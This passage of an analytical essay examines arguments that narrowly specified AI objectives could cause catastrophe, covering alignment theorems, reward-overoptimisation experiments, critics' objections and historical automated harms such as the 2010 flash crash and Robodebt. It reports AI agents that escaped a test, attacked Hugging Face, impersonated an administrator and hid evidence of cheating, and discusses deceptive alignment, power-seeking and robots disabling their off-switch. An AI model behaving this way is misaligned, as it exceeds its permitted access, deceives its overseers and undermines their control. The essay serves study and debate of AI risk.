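The paper considers much larger numbers. For the grid agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and the paper suggests that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might have to include millions or billions of them, and storing millions or billions of terabytes would be infeasible. With a divergence of 2.33 bits, the formula gives a million terabytes only if attainability is about one in 3.4 billion billion.

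But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than specifying a whole outcome. In the paper's own simplified calculation, it takes log₂(number of all outcomes / number of safe outcomes) bits, however long each outcome takes to write down. For example, a novel might contain half a million letters, but choosing some string of that length that begins with a vowel takes only a little over two bits, because nearly a fifth of all such strings do. The terabyte figure is right only if safe outcomes are almost as rare as possible.

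Safe outcomes may well be very rare. Random sensor readings and log entries would almost never describe a working grid, just as random blocks almost never make a city. If safety requires a million independent yes-or-no details to be right, as in the last row of the table, the bound is 31 gigabytes. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but far less than a million terabytes. So the bound can be prohibitive, but the paper's example does not show that it is.

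### Whether preferences generalise

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that finds out one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to one on Wednesday. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The formula is the same, except that *α* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Since hitting a cell is at least as easy as hitting any one outcome inside it, this factor is usually smaller.

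The paper argues that it would not be much smaller. Its argument relies on a special case where each policy leads to one definite outcome and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. A cell is then exactly as attainable as any single outcome in it, so grouping outcomes into cells gains nothing.

This special case leaves out ordinary noise. Suppose the grid's log includes the last digit from each of six thermometers, and these digits vary at random and matter to nobody. They have a million possible combinations, so no complete log can have an attainability above one in a million. If Theorem 1 applied, the designer would need at least a million times the divergence because of those digits alone. Defining the cells without regard to the digits removes this factor. Much of the difficulty of attaining a complete record of the future probably comes from detail of this kind.

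The size of the bound therefore depends on how many unrelated kinds of outcome human preferences distinguish. If a cell could be as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the attainability factor would be close to one. If dangerous loopholes are so varied that knowing about one does not help identify the next, the cells are narrow and the bound stays large. Most people who learned that loosening the safety thresholds was bad would guess that disabling the alarms was bad too. The theorems do not establish whether a learned reward would generalize in the same way to situations far from its training data, and that question remains open.

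Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. In the follow-up on definitions, Marklund and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this: people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution has shaped people to want the oxygen that the planet already has. Futures that are easy to reach may therefore be better than futures picked at random from all conceivable ones. This is more reassuring for a modestly capable agent than for a superintelligent one, which could reach many other futures.

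*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* avoids these independence assumptions but proves less. In one of its examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent's values match the designers' on the other three settings but rank the crash highest. The agent would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and would then crash the trains. In a continuous world, a similar proxy for the designers' values exists for any test that tolerates some error, however strict. One can build it by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst possible state. The paper acknowledges that such a spike is not particularly natural and that its results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

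### A goal nobody can revise and an agent that never settles for less

In the 2026 theorems, the designer specifies the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment, so in the simple case the designer has to prepare all 1,000 lists. A designer who could wait to see which list mattered would need only one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests continually updating the goal as a possible remedy. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, or it could learn from its surroundings what the designer wanted. The paper leaves the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future work.

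The theorems also assume that the agent finds the policy with the highest proxy reward out of all possible policies. No existing system can do that, and many are not designed to. Developers often train an AI system by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), stop the training early, and deploy the system with its parameters (the numbers that govern its behaviour) frozen. According to the paper's conclusion, such a system is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and the paper calls for research into when frozen systems are safe.

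This concession matters more than its place at the end suggests. According to the abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. That may be true of the objectives, but the theorems predict catastrophe only from an agent that maximises one. A deployed model may have learned habits that scored well in training without trying to maximise the score.

### Limiting what the agent can do

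If the danger comes from competence, one remedy is to have less of it. Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from the policies that are best for an agent that knows nothing. It then pays a penalty for moving away from them. It chooses its policy at random, with probabilities that maximise:

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting policies)

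Here *λ* is optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero the agent stays where it started, and as *λ* grows the penalty matters less. The paper proves that for any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive *λ* at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof builds a proxy by adding random noise to a faint copy of the true reward, then shows that the average true reward starts to rise as soon as *λ* rises above zero.

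The guarantee covers only proxies whose errors are unrelated to the true reward, so it may not cover the one a company has. It does not identify the best *λ*, and the improvement might be tiny.

Experiments had already produced curves with this shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised language models against imperfect proxies for it. They measured optimisation by how far the model's answers diverged from the original model's. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of this divergence, then levelled off and fell. They noticed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had found very similar curves in toy environments.

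Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They measured performance, *R*, by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and found that it closely fit the formula *R* = *d*(*u* − *v* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and *u* and *v* are constants. If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, for example, performance peaks at about 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and falls back to zero when *d* is about 7.4.

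How far to optimise should also depend on how much data about people's preferences the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) at MIT studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a model close to Marklund and colleagues'. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow about as fast as that logarithm, because faster growth risks over-optimisation and slower growth wastes some of the data.

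They tested the part about data with a large gold model and three smaller proxies, which they trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold reward. The plain logarithm accounted for 99.0 per cent, and a straight line for only 57 per cent. The reward therefore rises very slowly with more data, since 500 times as many comparisons raise the square root of the logarithm by only 40 per cent. A choice between two answers also conveys at most one bit about preferences, so even the largest dataset held at most 300,000 bits. That is about an eighth of the 2.33 million bits in the first row of the table, an amount that seems less trivial if people have to supply it one choice at a time.

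None of this work shows a catastrophe. In the MIT tests, the optimiser could only choose among, or reweight, 8,192 answers per prompt that an ordinary language model had already written, so the worst it could do was give a bad answer. The experiments support the curve's rise and fall, but they do not measure how far performance would fall if the agent controlled a power grid.

Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to the original or by stopping its training early. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends research on quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer selects an action from, for example, the top tenth of those available instead of always taking the best, so it is less likely to choose the one action whose score is badly wrong. All these methods reduce the prospect of finding solutions that people could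 not have found themselves, which is what made outcome-based objectives attractive. They also require someone to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model, but a power company would have only the proxy, whose score keeps rising after the peak.

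## Objections to the argument

The grid agent in the 2026 paper loosened safety thresholds that the company needed. Any engineer there would have known not to do this. Critics have long found it hard to believe that an agent supposedly far cleverer than the engineers would do it.

### A machine that clever would know what people meant

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) wrote that speculation about a "superintelligent — yet strangely mechanical" AI would remain science fiction until people understood intelligence better. In a 2023 public debate on AI risk, she responded to the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate the people who emit the carbon. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a post written in reply, she called this a fallacy because a machine smarter than people in every respect would also understand why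 they had made the request.

One good objection is that an agent capable of causing a catastrophe would also know what the request meant. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to predict what people will notice, believe and do, which takes a detailed model of what they want. An agent without such a model might misread the request, but it would also be too clumsy to be dangerous.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because an AI's abilities can be very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below human level at others. An agent could do a lot of damage if it was very good at breaking into computers but, like Wiener's bottle factory, could not tell what people want.

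The usual reply to the first half is that knowing what people meant is different from acting on it. A tax lawyer can recognise a loophole because she generally knows what the legislators intended. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general form of this reply. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues instead that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. But intelligence alone would not make an AI value anything in particular, so something else has to connect intelligence to that value.

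One objection is that language models learn to take account of what people mean. Developers train them on people's judgements of which answers are helpful, and people judge an answer by what they meant to ask. A chatbot asked for the quickest way to get paperclips will normally suggest buying them from a shop, not stealing them.

The objection therefore depends on how reliable the training is, and some evidence from 2026 is discouraging. A former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, says the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their behaviour was unsanctioned and even hid evidence of cheating. If so, they had the understanding that Melanie Mitchell says a clever machine would have, and it did not stop them. Mitchell's objection still works as a more modest claim about how well training works, which is much easier to test, but it fails as a proof that the danger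 is incoherent.

### Nobody would leave out the safeguards

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, objected on more practical grounds that even if a machine could pursue a stupid goal, nobody competent would give it one. He argued about this with Russell and others on Facebook in 2019, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

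Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and a person in the room will switch it off first with probability *p*. If the robot leaves her alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it presses a button that disables her, it scores 1 for certain, so pressing the button is better however small *p* is.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who sided with LeCun, replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If *q* is the probability that people stop the robot even after it presses the button, the robot presses only if *q* is less than *p*. LeCun proposed adding a safeguard to the objective, which amounts to subtracting a penalty *c* for disabling anyone. The robot then presses only if *q* + *c* is less than *p*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough to keep the robot from pressing. LeCun compared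 leaving out the safeguard to building a car without brakes.

LeCun is right in this example, and the fix is easy, but the penalty covers only one button. The robot could instead lock the kitchen door or, as Zador himself suggested, put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things they were trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written later, says that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Some of the confusion came from participants arguing about different robots, since what the robot does depends on *p*, *q* and *c*, and nobody fixed their values.

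LeCun's fallback was to change the objective whenever problems appeared. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own case, because a company full of capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users, and had found out only afterwards. LeCun considered the mistake unremarkable, comparing it to early jetliners losing their wings and early cars having no seat belts.

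He also claimed that a specialised machine built to neutralise a dangerous one would win "every time", given similar computing power. He offered little evidence for so strong a claim. Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, doubted that the answer was so simple. He worried that as agents grow more powerful, a badly chosen objective does more harm and leaves people less time to react, which is the council's difficulty with an agent that moves seven units between meetings. In his summary, LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and Russell would not. (Those are Bengio's numbers, not theirs.)

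By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision. The two sides still disagreed about how likely people are to build something very powerful whose objective they cannot revise. LeCun held that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell replied that fossil-fuel companies endanger the climate although nobody designed them to.

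### Today's models are not maximisers

LeCun also said in passing that nearly every AI system of the time was trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. This has turned out to matter more than his point about brakes. Marklund and colleagues concede much the same about frozen models, to which their theorems may not apply.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They pointed out that researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all those numbers at once towards the behaviour the developers reward, so they thought a secret aim was unlikely to survive. They also expected models to learn human values early, because human writing is full of them. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

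Their account suited the chatbots of 2023, which had learned mainly by imitating text and then from people's ratings. Developers have since put far more effort into training agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks with checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. The former OpenAI worker in DT Next describes today's models as "relentless problem solvers". Even sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period "notorious" for producing misalignment, citing a boat-racing agent that kept circling one area to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expected agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

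Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward only strengthens the habits that earned it. A coding agent may therefore learn to try another approach whenever something blocks it, without having any goal that lasts beyond the task.

This objection weakens the case for catastrophe much more than the case for mass harm. An agent that pursues a task persistently for only an afternoon could do mass harm if somebody gave it enough access. But it would have no reason to hoard resources for years or resist retirement, and the most frightening scenarios depend on an agent that does. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* notes that today's systems seem much more human than the classic arguments anticipated, though its full title adds, "That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky".

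### Ability in a laboratory is not power in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even to a true maximiser. They think the word "intelligence" has muddled the debate and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system becomes dangerous only if greater capability gives it greater power and that power leads to a loss of control. Researchers worried about superintelligence tend to assume that capability will bring power, so they try to make powerful systems well-behaved. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose to keep capability from turning into power through monitoring, audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

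Some critics also expect AI to gain power slowly, because inventing a method is much quicker than building a product on it and persuading organisations to change how they work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because their layouts had to be redesigned around it. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction but needed more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

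They use this to answer the paperclip maximiser argument. Suppose a company tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it. A system must do well in many unimportant jobs before it is given an important one, so a system that takes instructions too literally would fail early.

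This argument is strong against machines whose literal-mindedness shows early, but weaker against others. The council's agent had a spotless record up to *a* = 5. Andrew's agent would have seemed considerate at a gym whose software checked who was cancelling a reservation. A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this possibility, called deceptive alignment, as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage, partly because they can examine the system's internals.

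*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example somewhat supports that objection, since astronomers responded to their uncertainty by taking more measurements. The post also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

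The incidents of 2026 tested these claims. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before a model is in wide use. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

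The first of these admissions is the most damaging. Slow adoption limits the access that people give an agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from gaining more access without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so the attack didn't depend on any hospital or bank adopting them.

But the same essay claims, with some justification, that much of the framework held up. The agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, so people had a warning. The essay also argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, although controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to invest urgently in control. Their original position suggested that markets and regulators would largely provide it, whereas the new one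 depends on companies changing their behaviour.

Their views on the economy have changed less. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's large effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* also made the riskier predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critical post *AI is not normal technology* singles out those predictions as falsifiable. They matter here because the authors' confidence in human control rests partly on the belief that AI will never be much more capable than people assisted by AI. An agent that could persuade its supervisor to do anything could escape that control without bypassing the circuit breaker.

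### The theorems about instrumental goals prove less than people think

Some philosophers criticize the mathematics behind the claim that nearly any goal gives a machine reason to seek power. They think the claim is much weaker than is commonly believed.

Suppose, to illustrate the dispute, that a machine must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, in which it is switched off, and the second lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, there is a nine in ten chance that the second door is the better choice. Turner and colleagues proved a far more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that this usually includes not being switched off.

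This does not mean that nine machines in ten would seize control. If only one of the nine outcomes involves a takeover, only one goal in ten leads to it. Under other assumptions, the proportion is much higher. Suppose the machine can reach nine outcomes without seizing resources, including being switched off, and 90 more if it seizes them. Then 90 goals in 99 favour seizing resources. The result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes, and there is no agreed way to count them.

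In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more options later. Preserving current desires is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, but Gallow finds no such bias towards the other goals on the list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad identifies five challenges for the leading theorems and doubts that the theorems establish the kind of power-seeking that would disempower humanity.

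Both criticisms seem right about random goals, but developers do not pick goals at random, and their choices can weaken or strengthen the argument. If a developer makes being switched off the best outcome whenever someone presses the button, and the training works, the machine will let itself be switched off every time. But a company that tells an agent to raise its revenue has picked a goal for which money and computers are useful, whatever most goals are like. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem does not average over goals, but it assumes that the agent loses nothing overall by taking the resources. Zador's point about retaliation gives reason to doubt that assumption while people can still fight back.

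The philosophers have weakened the claim that nearly any machine is dangerous by default. Their objections mostly do not refute the smaller claim about narrow mandates, but anyone who uses it has to argue from the agent's particular goal and opportunities.

### The machine would not have the goal people gave it

Critics who expect worse outcomes object that it is far too optimistic to assume an AI will do exactly what it was told, because nobody knows how to make a machine adopt the goals people give it.

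Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Developers choose an objective and train a model to score well on it. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, it has its own objective, which may differ from the developers' as long as it produced good scores during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things and invented contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, and that these systems will end up with strange preferences that nobody chose.

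The post *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* explains the difference between outer and inner misalignment with a message from John to Mary. Outer misalignment is when John fails to ask for what he wants, and inner misalignment is when he asks perfectly well but Mary doesn't care, so a better-worded message wouldn't help. An AI that causes harm by doing exactly what it was told is a case of outer misalignment.

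A small experiment illustrates the second failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to go right, which had worked just as well during training.

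This objection replaces the first of the argument's four premises and keeps the other three. A goal that nobody chose can omit what people value just as easily as a badly written one, and the conflict over resources then has the same outcome. The remedies are very different, though, because a council worried about its wording can revise the instruction, but that does little to change what the agent has come to want. The objection also makes Gallow's random desires a somewhat better model, although training does not pick goals at random either.

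The main evidence against the argument is that present-day models mostly do as people ask. An AI whose real goal had nothing to do with its instructions should go wrong more often. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a model with its own objective might follow instructions during training to avoid being changed. But good behaviour is then compatible with either view, so to tell which is right, researchers would have to look inside the model or catch it behaving differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

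Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. An agent that cheats on a test may be pursuing the high score it was told to get, or it may have acquired a goal of beating tests that no longer depends on anyone's instructions. One way to check is to tell it that the score does not matter and that an honest failure is fine. If it stops cheating, the assigned goal was probably the cause, but if it continues, training has given it a goal that nobody asked for. It is rarely possible to tell the two apart from a news report of a single incident.

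### The fault lies with people

Other critics think the discussion focuses on the wrong issues. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures important issues. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that the company neglected very basic engineering practices that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and advertise how powerful its products are. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also reported that some experts thought the company was wrong to blame the technology.

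These critics are right that a company should not be able to blame its software. But negligence only explains how the agents got out and doesn't account for what they did afterwards. OpenAI, quoted by WNYC, said the AI went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". That description attributes no malice to the machine and is close to what Wiener feared. The former OpenAI worker in DT Next says the agents are neither sentient nor simply tools. Moody himself describes agents that impersonated a website's administrator, and he plainly does not think the problem is only one of vocabulary.

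People are more directly to blame under the argument about perfect execution than under the story of a rogue AI. If the machine did what the request required, responsibility lies with whoever wrote the request, gave the machine its access and decided that nobody needed to watch it.

Franzen's objection is about priorities, because he thinks people are much more likely to use AI to hurt one another than to lose control of it. He may well be right, but losing control of AI would still be a danger. The two dangers also overlap, since an agent that carries out any instruction to the letter is exactly what a malicious user wants. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the same downstream defences, such as better cybersecurity, help against both misuse and misalignment.

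Addressing one worry can also make the other worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would concentrate power and so make ordinary abuse worse. It could also leave defenders without capable AI. Franzen, like LeCun, expects friendly AI systems to help people fight a hostile one, but this works only if the people under attack can use them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, when Hugging Face was attacked, it turned to Chinese models because limits on the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models prevented it from using them to defend itself.

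### What evidence could settle

Most of these disputes contain a factual question and a conceptual one, and people often answer one with evidence about the other.

| Objection | What evidence could settle | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| A clever machine would know what people meant, and nobody would leave out the safeguards | How often agents that can state the user's intention act against it; how soon developers notice and correct a bad objective | Whether intelligence by its nature includes good aims |
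| Today's models are not maximisers | Whether agents go on gathering access or resisting shutdown once a task is over | How maximiser-like a system must be before the theorems are a useful guide |
| Ability is not power | How quickly organisations hand over important decisions; whether methods of control keep up with capability | How much weight to give a catastrophe whose true probability may be zero |
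| The theorems on instrumental goals are weak | Whether seizing resources actually pays for a particular agent with a particular goal | Which goals and outcomes to count, and how |
| Machines will not have the goals people give them | Whether bad behaviour changes with the instructions; what researchers find inside the models | What it means for a neural network to have a goal at all |
| The fault lies with people | Whether basic precautions would have prevented an incident; how much harm comes from misuse | How to divide the blame between those who build an agent and those who instruct it |

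## Whether earlier automated systems did mass harm by working as designed

Simple automated systems have been in charge of money, benefits and news for years, so the argument about narrow goals can be checked against their record. The Brookings essay cites a stock market crash, YouTube's recommendations and military drones in simulations, and describes all three as "perfect execution of programmed objectives". It omits two stronger cases, both government systems that wrongly accused people of owing money or committing fraud.

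Each case has to show that a system was given a narrow mandate, carried it out as written, and caused harm by doing so. Most of the disputes are about whether carrying out the mandate caused the harm.

### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the swing. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that oversee futures and share trading, investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (September 2010).

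In their account, the trouble began when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. (An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares.) According to the report's summary, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in edited form, the company used a program designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

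Tying sales to volume normally keeps a big seller from swamping the market, because the program slows down when few people are trading. But the rule counts every trade, including those that bring in no new buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000 in a minute, the program tries to sell 18,000.

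Something like this seems to have happened. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, probably bought many of the program's first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the selling program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3 per cent.

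With few other buyers, the firms then began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. The value of buy orders for E-minis fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of its level that morning, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

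Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms that normally trade individual shares had their own automatic pauses, and so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Firms that must always quote a price had left placeholder quotes as low as a penny and as high as $100,000, and some orders were filled at those prices. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, but they let sales at half price stand.

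The selling program did exactly what the company had told it to do, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used a mixture of manual orders and programs based on price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The comparison is imperfect because on 6 May investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the money waiting to buy E-minis had fallen by 55 per cent before the program started. Still, the slower sale suggests that leaving price and time out of the instruction made a difference.

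It is less certain that the program caused the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had a reason to defend its customer and its market, but the official figures fit its account, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports a similar finding by Nanex, a market data firm, which concluded that the program never took liquidity, meaning that it posted offers and waited for buyers instead of selling to existing bids.

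*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of everybody else. A later version adds that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. If so, the fast programs were also behaving as they did on any other day.

The authorities later found another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept $170 million to $200 million or more of sell orders in the market that day, at least a fifth of all those waiting. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steep fall began. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader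 blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

If Sarao caused the crash, it was a case of misuse, not perfect execution. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did. They reconstructed every order to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think the large sale and the unsettled market are enough to explain the crash. They are less sure that the five-second pause ended it. Trade reports had been arriving later and later, and prices recovered just after the late reports began to be labeled as delayed, which may have reassured traders.

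In *The Flash Crash*, a paper in Management Science, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence for another explanation, that the links between markets broke down first. Normally, when a price falls in one market, traders buy there and sell in another, which spreads the selling across markets. Without those traders, a large seller has to rely on buyers in its own market. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and he says that nobody yet understands the crash's true cause.

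In the flash crash, a program therefore fulfilled a narrow mandate, but it could not have done the damage without many other programs. The Brookings essay also misidentifies the instruction responsible. It says high-frequency algorithms triggered the crash by optimising for speed and profit, but the program that the official report chiefly blames took neither into account.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

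Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count that A$1,000 as earnings in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and would send her a bill.

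Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. Students fare especially badly because the academic year does not match the tax year.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,300 each. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. In *Final report of the Royal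 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

Some of the harm was irreparable. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Their evidence does not establish how many deaths the scheme caused, but it shows how badly a false debt notice can harm someone who is already poor. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

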